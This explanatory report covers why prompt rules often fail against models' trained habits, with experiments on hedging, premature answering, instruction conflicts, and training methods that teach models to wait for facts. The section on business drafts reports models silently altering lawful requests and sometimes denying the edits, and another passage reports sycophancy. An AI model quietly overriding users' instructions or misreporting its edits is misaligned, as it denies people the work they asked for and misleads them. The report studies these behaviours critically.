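Prompts can change some habits easily. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, measured how often models hedge with words like "perhaps" or "it depends". It tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 factual questions and 50 questions of opinion. Each model answered each question three times: once as written, once with an invitation to add caveats, and once with the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini scored all 900 replies from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (hedging dominates).

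| | Caveats invited | Question alone | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On opinion questions, the score fell from 2.38 to 0.43, but about 40% of that drop comes from the invitation to hedge. The fall from 1.59 to 0.43 is a fairer measure of the demand's effect, and it is still large. All three models ended up with similarly low scores.

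The demand also explicitly bans qualifiers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a commanding tone from that of a plain instruction not to hedge. A human scorer gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on 67 of 100 replies and came within one point on 92. More importantly, the experiment measured style, not accuracy. When asked whether eating meat is ethical, Claude said it isn't, then criticised its own answer as misleading because it had left out the qualifications.

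Hedging is much easier to reduce than premature answering, because the model only has to leave out certain phrases. An operator who uses the "just tell me" demand to make a model sound more decisive should check that it doesn't also make premature answers more common, since it is close to an instruction to always answer.

### Whether two small gains were real

The deferral rule seemed to help OLMo-2-13B and Phi-4. The table compares their scores with those of Llama-3.1-8B, which got worse. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes each model's scores with and without the rule are independent and equally uncertain.

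| | Without the rule (95% interval) | With the rule | Rough 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 54.4 (47.6 to 61.1) | 61.3 | −3 to +16 |
| Phi-4 | 61.2 (54.6 to 67.8) | 67.9 | −3 to +16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 (38.3 to 51.4) | 31.3 | −23 to −4 |

With the rule, OLMo and Phi-4 score just above the interval for the untreated model, by 0.2 and 0.1 points respectively. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in the untreated score, and the score with the rule could also be off by several points. When the calculation includes both uncertainties, each gain is compatible with no change or a small loss, so neither is significant. Llama's loss is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

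The rough calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it doesn't account for both conditions using the same 103 problems. An unusually hard set would lower both scores and leave the difference mostly unaffected. A paired comparison accounts for this by subtracting the success rate without the rule from the success rate with it for each problem, then calculating the uncertainty from those 103 differences.

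How much pairing helps depends on whether the same problems are hard in both conditions. If the success rates on individual problems correlate above about 0.5, the paired intervals for both gains would exclude zero. Chen and colleagues ran a paired comparison for their trained models, and the lower ends of the intervals were all at least 13.5 points. They don't report one for the rule, so we don't know whether the paired intervals for its two gains exclude zero. Anyone with the results for each problem could check this without running more conversations.

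### How many cases a test needs

An operator often wants to know whether a rule has slightly damaged something that worked before. Suppose a support assistant resolves 80% of ordinary requests and the operator wants to detect a fall to 77%. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, which is called 80% power. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84. The number of independent cases needed for each prompt is

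n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The difference is squared in the denominator, so larger effects need far fewer cases. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 cases per prompt, while detecting a drop in premature answers from 90% of conversations to 60% takes only about 30. An operator can therefore see within an afternoon that a rule has reduced premature answers without knowing whether it has caused failures in 3% of other cases.

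Pairing reduces the number of cases needed here too. If both prompts handle the same cases and the outcome differs on 10% of them, about 870 cases are enough to detect the three-point fall. With five turns per conversation, that comes to around 8,700 replies across both prompts. This is affordable for many products. For comparison, Arize spent $209 on the 2,345 model calls in its experiment.

Repeating the same cases is a poor substitute for adding new ones. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, nine extra runs of each add nothing. In practice results vary between runs, so extra runs help a little. The Stanford interval for OLMo shows roughly how much. It would have been about 3 points either side if the 1,030 conversations had been independent, but it is nearly 7, which is what about 210 independent conversations would give.

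The same problem affects any set of related cases, such as several questions about one document or 20 conversations with the same customer. Kutomanov cites work by Miller in which accounting for related questions made standard errors up to three times larger. The hedging experiment also treats its 900 replies as independent, although each question appears nine times. Its main effect is large enough to remain after correcting for this, but the smaller differences between models might not be.

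### A test procedure

The steps below assume that the operator has a draft rule and can replay conversations with a simulated user.

1. Collect conversations in which someone has marked the turn where the last necessary fact arrives. Include some like the snowball problem, and run them all without the rule first.

2. Count premature answers, over-deferral and correct final answers separately.

3. Write at least four or five paraphrases of the rule, and try it in different positions. If only one wording works, it may stop working after a small edit to the prompt. Choose the best wording on one set of conversations and measure it on another, because the winner has usually been lucky. If ten equally good wordings each have a true success rate of 80% and each gets its own 100 cases, the best will score about 86% on average.

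4. Remove the lines of the full prompt one at a time and run the test again, as Anthropic has done with its own prompts. This can reveal an old instruction that works against the new rule, or a clause that does nothing. If two lines say much the same thing, removing either one may have no effect, so remove them together as well.

5. Repeat the test on every model the product uses, and again whenever the vendor releases a new version. As the Stanford results showed, a gain on one model is weak evidence about the next.

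6. Include tasks the rule was not written for. Some users put everything in their first message, some want only a rough estimate, and some ask about opening hours. A deferral rule should leave all of these conversations alone, and the operator will need the larger samples here, because the damage is likely to be small and spread across many kinds of request.

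## When trained habits outweigh instructions

When an operator tries several wordings of a rule and none works, the obstacle may be a trained habit. How much an instruction can change that habit depends partly on how strongly training rewarded the behaviour.

### How training can reward an early answer

In the first message of the snowball problem, the user asks when Jay will be ready. The model could ask how fast he works, or assume a rate and write out a full solution. In one common form of post-training, human raters compare two replies to the same message without seeing how the rest of the conversation would have gone. Many raters will probably prefer the solution because it looks finished and the question doesn't yet give them an answer.

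A modest preference can turn into a very strong habit. Developers often train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If p is the share of raters who prefer the answer to the question, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this procedure is

odds of answering after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

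Suppose the model starts equally likely to answer or ask, 70% of raters prefer the answer, and β is 0.2. The odds become (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the model answers at once 98.6% of the time. The numbers are made up and real training only approximates this formula, but the example shows how a 70% preference can produce near-certain behaviour.

Suppose a deferral rule makes asking 20 times as likely relative to answering. A model that started with odds of 69 to 1 in favour of answering early would still do so 78% of the time, while one that started at 2 to 1 would do so only 9% of the time. The rule would look far more effective on the second model, even though it changed the odds by the same factor on both.

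Researchers have documented this process best for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found the habit in five leading assistants. It also found that, in the human preference data developers use for training, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply a rater preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Released products have since shown similar habits. One version of GPT-4o was overly flattering, and some OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins.

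No comparable analysis of preference data supports the same explanation for premature answers. Models can also have the opposite habit, deferring when they could answer. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of models as auditors of clinical prediction networks, many replies declined tasks that left some choice open. The researchers added an instruction telling the model that it had one reply and nobody to ask, so it should pick the most defensible option and name it. This followed published guidance for GPT-6 models, which notes that they tend to ask when more input would change the result. An operator of such a model may need to instruct it to answer rather than defer.

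### Instructions against the pattern of a conversation

A model's earlier replies can work against an instruction, as can its weights. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested how strongly those replies influenced 13 models. In one version, the user told the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then inserted between 1 and 50 turns in which the assistant answered "EU", as if the model had written them, and looked at what it wrote next. Other versions called for full replies, such as translations into Russian after a series of translations into French.

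The table shows how often seven of the models followed the instruction, in per cent, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| | Fixed word or phrase | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

General ability does not explain why scores range from 1% to 99%. Neither results on a hard science exam nor results on a standard test of instruction following significantly predicted a model's score on fixed phrases. Reasoning before the reply helped both models it was tested on, raising GPT-5.2 from 57% to 92% on full replies and Hermes-4 from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases. But in one trace, Hermes-4 still wrote "EU" after working out that the earlier "EU" replies were mistakes and deciding to write "USA" from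 then on.

The same experiment also shows the effect of training. Some instructions agreed with the model's training, such as to say "I love being helpful" or that the earth is round, while the inserted replies said the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 followed these instructions 87% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two, so that the instructions went against training and the replies agreed with it, Opus followed the instructions 6% of the time. Both cases had the same number of contrary replies, so most of the difference must come from what training had made Opus inclined to say. For Llama 3.3, the difference was one percentage point.

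In a sharded conversation, a model's trained habit of answering too early can combine with its tendency to copy its earlier replies. When it answers the first message prematurely, it has no earlier replies to copy. By the fourth message, the transcript may contain three premature answers, which make another more likely. OffTopicEval similarly found that assistants that had answered one out-of-scope request then accepted most of the next ones.

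Short labels seem especially easy to copy. Camassa and Shiller asked three models to classify each question as science or humanities, after a run of turns that wrongly gave "economics". GPT-5.2 followed the instruction only 17% of the time. It followed instructions to write one to three sentences on a set topic 79% or 94% of the time, depending on the topic. A readiness flag is also a short label that the model repeats at every turn. After four correct READY: NO flags, repetition alone may make a fifth NO more likely when the model should switch to YES. Nobody has tested this, but an operator could by deleting old flags from the transcript.

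### When the user contradicts the system prompt

A user may also contradict a deferral rule in the system prompt by writing "just give me a number". OpenAI's published rules for its models put the operator's instruction first when the two conflict. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models behave that way, using conflicting instructions for which a program can check which one the model followed. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for fewer than five.

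When given an instruction without a conflicting one, the six models followed it in 75 to 91% of cases. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, Qwen-7B followed the system prompt in only 10% of cases on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30% and GPT-4o-mini in 46%, the highest of the six. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's rate on short prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%, but Qwen-7B's only from 10.1% to 11.8%. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than whether an instruction came from the system prompt or the user.

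Both the position of the instructions and the models' habits contribute to these failures. The user's instruction comes later and sits next to the task, which favours it whatever the model's habits. The models also preferred some instructions to others, which Geng and colleagues measured by putting both instructions in the user's message. The preference for the latest instruction is itself partly trained. In *IHEval* (2025), models did almost as well when a user changed a request mid-conversation (84.2) as when there was no conflict (85.9), which the paper attributes to training models to follow the most recent request.

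The models tested in *Control Illusion* are old, and developers have since trained newer ones to give system prompts priority. The 10% and 46% figures are therefore a poor guide to current products, though the test is easy to repeat.

### Rules that contradict what the model has learned

Chess offers a cleaner test of trained habits, because models have learned from a great many ordinary games. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up neighbouring pieces, so a move that is strong in ordinary chess can be disastrous. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* tested models on 200 positions where this happens, with the atomic rule stated in the system prompt. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the average loss in winning chances was 2.1 to 4.6 times as high under the atomic rule as under ordinary chess.

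Unfamiliarity with atomic chess could explain part of that, but not the cases in which a model reasoned that a move broke the stated rule and then played it anyway. Like the models that noticed a missing premise and still answered, these models understood the instruction but did not act on it.

Operators see a milder version of this when they use a model to classify text. What counts as toxic differs between a gaming chat and a news site, and the model already has its own sense of the word. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label messages from five datasets, first with only the category's name and then with the dataset's own definition. The definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%.

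Various prompts corrected 34.8% of the initial errors on average. Judging by the number of cases, that average seems to include prompts with deliberately wrong definitions, so it doesn't reliably measure what a good prompt can do. A separate three-step attempt, which gave the model examples, the correct definition and a request to reconsider, fixed only 18.7% of errors. Errors the model had made with high confidence were the hardest to correct.

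The definitions still influenced the models. Wrong definitions that were too narrow made them flag 7 to 12 percentage points too few messages, and ones that were too broad made them flag 9 to 13 points too many. The definition changed how readily the models flagged messages overall, but many individual judgments stayed the same. Some of the persistent "errors" may be faults in the labels, since one of the wrong definitions scored slightly higher than the right one (82.6%).

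*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested trained habits directly against instructions by reassigning definitions among categories of political text. The models rarely followed the new definitions. Fine-tuning reinforced the categories' original meanings and did not reliably make models follow the written definitions, so operators should not expect retraining on labelled examples to improve this.

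A prompt can often override the usual meaning of a single word. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models translating a sentence used the meaning the prompt gave for a word about 75% of the time, and often did so even when told to ignore it. Changing "means" to "may mean" cut the rate to 57%. The usual meaning still has some influence. When Wang (2026) defined "doctor" as "forest" in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, the old association with hospitals weakened the preference for the new meaning. The same kind of interference appeared in all 11 models.

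### Reasoning that continues after the answer is clear

Training can also instil a habit of working on a problem for too long. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 prompts that call for a very short reply or none. One prompt gives a recipe that uses 200 mL of milk, with 60% going into the batter and the rest split equally between frosting and glaze, but the frosting takes 70 mL. An equal split of the remaining 80 mL would be 40 mL each, so the right response is to point out the contradiction.

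The researchers ran the prompts with and without instructions that told the model, among other things, not to answer an unanswerable question. The table shows the percentage of correct replies within 1,000 tokens in each case.

| | Unanswerable questions | Faulty maths | Nonexistent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 → 98 | 16 → 68 | 72 → 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 12 → 82 | 0 → 4 | 96 → 100 |
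| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 76 | 0 → 100 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 12 |

o3-mini looks hopeless here mainly because of the token limit. Without a limit, both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 outperformed GPT-4o on average once they had the instructions. The instructions therefore did much more for the final reply than for the length of the reasoning. They did shorten it, from as much as 70 times GPT-4o's token count to between 2 and 20 times.

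The instructions backfired on one type of prompt, where the model had to answer only what the user explicitly asked. GPT-4o's score on these prompts fell from 84% to 8%, though there were only 25 of them. These models date from early 2025 or before. Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which an operator should try before writing an instruction about reasoning effort.

### Business drafts with unannounced changes

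Users notice when a model refuses, but they may not notice when it changes what they asked for. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) reported how often this happened with 145 lawful, clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated or writing a staff policy. Each of 15 models answered every request once. A reply counted as a silent override if it weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change. Suggestions kept clearly apart from the draft were acceptable.

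Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. Gemini 4 Neon came next with 13.8%, then GPT-6.2 Sol with 12.4%. Both Claude figures count requests without a usable result as not overridden. Excluding those requests, the rates are 46.3% and 35.8%.

The overrides clustered in sensitive subjects. The two Claude models' combined override rate was 70.8% in legal work, 66.7% in one group of staffing tasks, and 65.4% in both healthcare operations and financial management. The percentages imply only 12 or 13 requests in each area, so the exact rates are uncertain. On those counts, the four areas would account for about a third of the requests and nearly two thirds of the two models' overrides.

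Waseem AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells its own AI models to businesses and so competes with Anthropic. That is a reason to want an independent replication, particularly because deciding what counts as an override is partly subjective. If a user asks for payment within 30 days and the draft adds a grace period, most readers would call that an override, but a softer tone in a warning letter is harder to classify. A strict standard would raise every model's rate, though, and would not by itself explain a sixfold gap.

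Some of these changes may come from caution that Anthropic trained on purpose, since a developer would most want a model to be careful about law, health, staffing and money. Making the changes without telling the user is harder to defend as intended behaviour. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude allows the model to decline part of a task only if it does so openly, and treats a quietly watered-down result as dishonest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests, but refusal tests would not reveal this problem because a softened contract does not count as a refusal.

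An older Claude model, Claude Opus 4.7, did object openly in another experiment. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that when told to suppress its reasoning, the model did the task while challenging the instruction in 17 of 100 cases and refused in 8. GPT-5 did the task while challenging the instruction in 5 cases and refused in 16. An open objection is useful to an operator because it shows which instruction the model resists.

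Other altered drafts may be plain mistakes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studies errors that models introduce during long editing jobs. AlShikh tried to find the cause by challenging the Claude models over 65 overrides, for up to four turns each. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted substituting its own judgment, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence, because the FlipFlop experiment showed that models often give way when a user presses them. The concentration of overrides in sensitive subjects is a better reason to suspect a habit, since random mistakes would probably spread more evenly.

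### Whether a prompt can overturn a habit

Some models have trained habits that are hard to override with a prompt, a difficulty Chen and colleagues describe, but there are clear exceptions. A demand for a straight answer nearly eliminated hedging, and one added sentence made Llama-3.3-70B refuse most disguised requests.

Current models provide further exceptions. In *ArrivalBench* (2026), AI agents built software to process incoming data, and some of the software gave wrong results without an error message. A one-paragraph warning that data might arrive late, twice or out of order cut these silent failures from 16.7% to 0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 7.0% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rates with the warning could still be as high as 7.5%. A smaller model given the same warning failed silently 35.1% of the time.

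The required answer format alone can affect whether a model rejects an impossible problem. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on problems with contradictory requirements. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected none of 30 such problems under the ordinary prompt, but rejected 15 when the researchers changed only the required answer format. It also wrongly rejected two sound problems.

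In both experiments, the prompt reminded the model of something it could do and had no strong reason to avoid. The atomic chess rule, by contrast, had to override a well-learned alternative at every move. A deferral rule is probably an intermediate case, because the model can ask questions but has learned to produce answers.

How much weight a model gives to an instruction is a result of its training. The range from 1% to 99% in Camassa and Shiller's experiment suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the 13 models also differ in size and design. Their comparison of three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B is better evidence, since all three start from the same base network. The model followed 4% of the full-reply instructions after supervised fine-tuning, and 22% after a further stage that trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable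 answers did not increase this share. Llama 3.3 followed 70%, compared with 57% for Llama 3.1, which had less instruction training.

A prompt that fails on one model may therefore work on another that has the same habit but gives more weight to instructions. An operator who can choose between vendors may be able to fix the problem by switching models, without any training.

### Telling a habit from a badly written instruction

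The turn at which the rule fails helps narrow down the cause. If the model answers early in response to the first message, its earlier replies cannot be the cause. If it waits for three turns and then lapses, the earlier replies may have contributed. The operator can test how much by replacing them with ones that follow the rule and running the last turn again.

The operator also needs to know whether the model can do what the rule asks. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small models the same input with two instructions, one for the usual task and one for a clearly defined alternative. A model that does the usual task both times has fallen back on habit. If a model tends to answer before it has enough information, the operator could show it an unfinished conversation and ask only for a list of the missing facts. If the list is right but the model still answers early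 in normal use, habit is the more likely explanation, because the model can identify what is missing. If the list is wrong, the rule should name the facts the model needs.

Rewording a rule helps show whether the rule is weak or the model is ignoring it. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and Wang (2026) have a model label the same texts under two different definitions, and then under two wordings of the same definition to see how much the labels change when the meaning doesn't. An operator can run the same test on a deferral rule by comparing the effect of rewording it with the effect of replacing it with its opposite, an instruction to answer at once. If reversing the rule changes the model's behaviour no more than rewording it does, the model is hardly using the rule. If two wordings of the same rule give very different results,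 the wording deserves more work.

A rule that works alone but fails inside the full prompt probably conflicts with another instruction. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that some pairs of instructions are hard to follow together even though they don't contradict each other. It also found that these conflicts partly explain why models follow fewer instructions as the list grows. "Be concise and helpful" and "list everything that is missing" could be such a pair.

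Asking the model whether it will follow the rule is much less useful. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow Camassa and Shiller's fixed-phrase instructions 14% of the time, but followed them 93% of the time. The model's reasoning is a better source, where the vendor makes it visible. If the reasoning shows that the model misread the rule, the rule needs rewriting. If the model restates the rule correctly and then breaks it, clearer wording is unlikely to help.

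## Training the behaviour into the model

If no wording of a rule works, an operator with access to the weights can train the model instead. Chen and colleagues trained the same five models on which they had tested the prompts and gates. Their method, Found in Conversation, first teaches a model to wait for the facts and then teaches it to use them properly. It needs no stronger model as a teacher, because each model already does much better when it gets all the facts in one message, and its own single-message answers can serve as the example.

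### Writing the practice conversations

The first stage has four steps:

1. **Split the problems.** GPT-4o cut GSM8K maths problems into three to eight shards, using the recipe from the original benchmark. None of these problems is among the 103 in the test. The researchers kept a problem only if every model's accuracy held up when it received the shards as a list, both in order and shuffled.
2. **Write the deferrals.** GPT-4o-mini wrote a short reply for every turn before the last. About 45% are questions and the rest are statements, and they vary in tone, length and format so that the model doesn't just memorise one phrase. Early deferrals are general. Later ones may ask for a particular fact, but only if a check by GPT-4o-mini confirms that the user is about to supply it.
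3. **Collect the final answers.** Each model answered every problem ten times with all the shards in one message, and the researchers kept its correct answers. For the few problems a model never solved, they used the GSM8K solution.
4. **Fine-tune.** The researchers trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and left the original weights alone.

In a practice conversation for the snowball problem, the reply to the first message might be "Could you tell me more?" The reply to the third might be "How many snowballs does Jay want?", and the reply to the fifth might be a calculation that gives 5 hours as the answer. Because the final answer is in the model's own words, fine-tuning mostly changes when the model answers, not how it solves the problem.

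### Learning from its own single-message answers

Fine-tuning on fixed examples tends to leave a model too reluctant to answer, so the second stage uses self-distillation. The teacher is the original model, which reads all the shards in one message. The student is the fine-tuned model, which receives them turn by turn. One training step works like this:

1. The student goes through the conversation and writes its own reply at every turn before the last.
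2. The teacher writes an answer to the single-message version.
3. The software feeds that answer to both models one token at a time, and records the probability each gives to every possible next token. For the student, the answer follows its own conversation.
4. The software adjusts the student's adapter to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Only the final answer counts, so the student gets no direct correction for its earlier replies.

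The quantity that training reduces is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over the answer:

loss = (1/n) × [JS(p₁, q₁) + JS(p₂, q₂) + … + JS(pₙ, qₙ)]

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q)

KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / m(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, pₜ is the teacher's set of probabilities for token t, qₜ is the student's, and m is the average of the two. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. JS is zero when the teacher and student assign identical probabilities, and ln 2, about 0.69, when they assign probability to entirely different tokens.

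Suppose, using invented numbers, that the answer has reached "so each hour Jay gains". The teacher has read about the melting and assigns "12" a probability of 0.9 and "20" a probability of 0.1. The student has "3 hours" in its transcript and assigns them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence at that token is 0.148. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.010. This signal is useful because it corrects the student at the exact token where the early answer misleads it.

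### What the training recovered

The table shows percentages before and after both stages of training. The starting figure in the second row is the single-turn ceiling.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, sharded | 39.2 → 60.4 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 82.4 |
| Accuracy, all shards in one message | 60.2 → 52.6 | 71.5 → 72.3 | 85.0 → 82.6 | 82.2 → 77.8 | 89.4 → 88.0 |
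| Sharded accuracy after training, as share of ceiling | 100 | 100 | 93 | 94 | 92 |
| Over-deferral | 17.7 → 3.1 | 22.2 → 3.3 | 5.0 → 0.9 | 12.4 → 2.3 | 13.1 → 1.9 |

Every model gained about 20 points or more. Over-deferral fell to less than a fifth of its former rate, so the models had learned to wait but were also much more likely to answer at the end. Conversations with four of the models used 17 to 33% fewer tokens, because short deferrals replaced long solutions based on guesses.

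After training, the smallest model scored 7.6 points lower when it received everything in one message. Chen and colleagues suggest that a 3-billion-parameter network has little spare capacity for new behaviour. The confidence intervals before and after training overlap, so chance may account for some of the drop. Even so, the trained model does better with the facts spread over several messages (60.4%) than with all of them at once (52.6%), which is strange and not what an operator would want. The other four models' scores changed by at most 4.4 points.

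Conversation lengths suggest that the rule, the flag and the gates did more damage by suppressing final answers than by blocking lucky early guesses. A correct answer ends a conversation, so if the untrained models had often guessed right early, their conversations would have been shorter than those of the trained models. But the averages for all models, trained or not, are between 5.27 and 5.39 turns. Unless the trained models made just as many lucky guesses, only around one conversation in eight can have ended a turn early because of one.

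### Waiting was less than half of the gain

On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning alone raised sharded accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding off-policy distillation, which uses conversations with prewritten deferrals, raised it to 60.0%. Using on-policy distillation instead, where the student writes its own earlier replies, raised it to 71.7%.

The stage that teaches waiting accounted for 10.9 of the 27.0 points. The largest gain, 11.7 points, came from practising on the student's own earlier replies. These results come from only one model, and over-deferral probably lowered the score after fine-tuning. But they suggest that even a perfectly followed deferral rule would leave much of the loss, because the model also has to learn to combine facts from several messages. The oracle gate result also suggests this.

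It may also explain how training handles the fourth message of the snowball problem, where the facts look complete. The trained model may well answer too early there (the paper does not report how often trained models still do). But the student practised on its own outputs, including wrong answers, so it also practised recovering from them.

Ordinary distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 39.2% to 30.7%. The larger model has the same unwanted behaviour, so its outputs are poor training examples.

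Two further checks on Llama-3.1-8B support the main result. When the model itself, rather than GPT-4o-mini, wrote the deferrals, it reached 70.1%, so it was not learning the behaviour from a better model. In the other check, the simulated user stated false values and corrected them later. On 20 problems, the trained model scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes.

### Databases and tool calls

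The researchers then moved the maths-trained models to two other tasks, writing database queries and making API calls. They added only a short round of fine-tuning on final answers, which included nothing to teach the models to wait. This round used 96 to 201 examples for databases and 45 to 67 for API calls.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
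| Databases, sharded | 25.3 → 51.1 | 31.4 → 62.0 | 39.7 → 70.9 | 31.5 → 58.3 | 38.5 → 82.2 |
| Databases, ceiling | 33.2 | 65.4 | 80.4 | 49.9 | 85.0 |
| API calls, sharded | 37.8 → 76.2 | 45.0 → 84.9 | 42.4 → 85.0 | 27.9 → 65.5 | 29.9 → 89.0 |
| API calls, ceiling | 84.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 | 62.0 | 67.3 |

These gains are even larger than those in maths, but waiting can't explain all of them, because four of the ten trained scores are above the ceiling. Phi-4's score on API calls is 22 points above it. The checker for API calls rejects anything in the wrong format. The untrained Phi-4 and OLMo often got the format wrong, and the extra examples fixed that. Separating the two effects would require giving the same examples to models without the maths training, and the paper reports no such test.

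This last round took between 0.7 and 6 hours on one A100, a common data-centre processor. The maths training ran on a single machine with eight A100 or H100 processors, but the paper doesn't report how long it took.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to wait, if waiting earns a reward. Rewarding only correct answers encourages the model to guess at each turn. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two kinds of practice conversation. In one, the user eventually gives every fact, and the model earns a point for a correct final answer. In the other, the user withholds some facts, and the model earns a point if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Training starts with complete problems and splits them into more pieces, up to five, as the model's average reward rises.

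This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on sharded maths from 59.8% to 79.2%, and the Stanford method raised it from 58.9% to 78.7%. The two training methods are quite different but ended within a point of each other, which is good evidence that the gain does not depend on the details of either.

Transfer was less consistent without examples from the new tasks. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 38.5% to 65.4% on databases, but only from 35.0% to 49.3% on API calls. It scores above 90% on API calls when everything is in one message. Fine-tuning the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested, and made it abstain more often but left its maths accuracy almost unchanged, at 60.3%.

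The balance between the two kinds of conversation matters a lot. The next table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B as the share of conversations with withheld facts increases. The task score is sharded accuracy as a percentage of single-message accuracy, averaged over four tasks. The abstention score is the percentage of unsolvable conversations in which the model declined to answer.

| Share with withheld facts | Task score | Abstention score |
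|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0 | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 0.1 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.2 | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 0.4 | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 92.8 |

At 0.5 the model abstains nearly always, including when it has all the facts, and its task score is less than half that of the untrained model. A rough calculation shows why. Let m be the share of conversations with withheld facts and a the model's accuracy on the complete ones. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, it earns m on average by always abstaining and (1 − m) × a by always answering. Abstaining pays better when

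m > a / (1 + a)

The untrained model's sharded accuracy was 44.4% in maths and 15.0% in coding, the two subjects used for training. At those accuracies, the threshold is 31% for maths and 13% for coding. A real model can partly tell the conversations apart, so its threshold is somewhat higher, but the collapse between 0.3 and 0.5 is still consistent with these estimates.

Results can be as sensitive to training settings as to the wording of a prompt. By default, the program made conversations longer once the average reward reached 80% of its level on complete problems. Lowering that threshold to 60% cut the task score from 71.9 to 40.9, which was again worse than no training.

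### Training the readiness check

The readiness flag failed as a prompt, but a model can learn such a check through training. Gu and colleagues found that reasoning models often identify a missing premise but answer anyway. They developed a method called Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model first writes a short block that lists what the question provides, looks for gaps, and concludes ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If it concludes UNANSWERABLE, it must stop reasoning and say that information is missing.

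The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 1,091 examples of this format and then used reinforcement learning. The reward has four parts:

- one point for following the format
- one point if the final reply matches the verdict
- one point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, and minus one for abstaining on a complete question
- up to a tenth of a point either way for length, applied only to failures, which favours shorter replies when a fact is missing and longer ones when the question is complete

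They compared it with the check-first prompt and with plain reinforcement learning, which used only the third part of the reward. All figures are percentages.

| | Abstained, fact missing: DeepSeek-14B | Abstained, fact missing: Qwen3-30B | Correct, question complete: DeepSeek-14B | Correct, question complete: Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6 | 21.1 | 91.8 | 97.5 |
| Check-first prompt | 52.7 | 65.8 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
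| Plain reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 63.6 | 90.3 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 93.4 |

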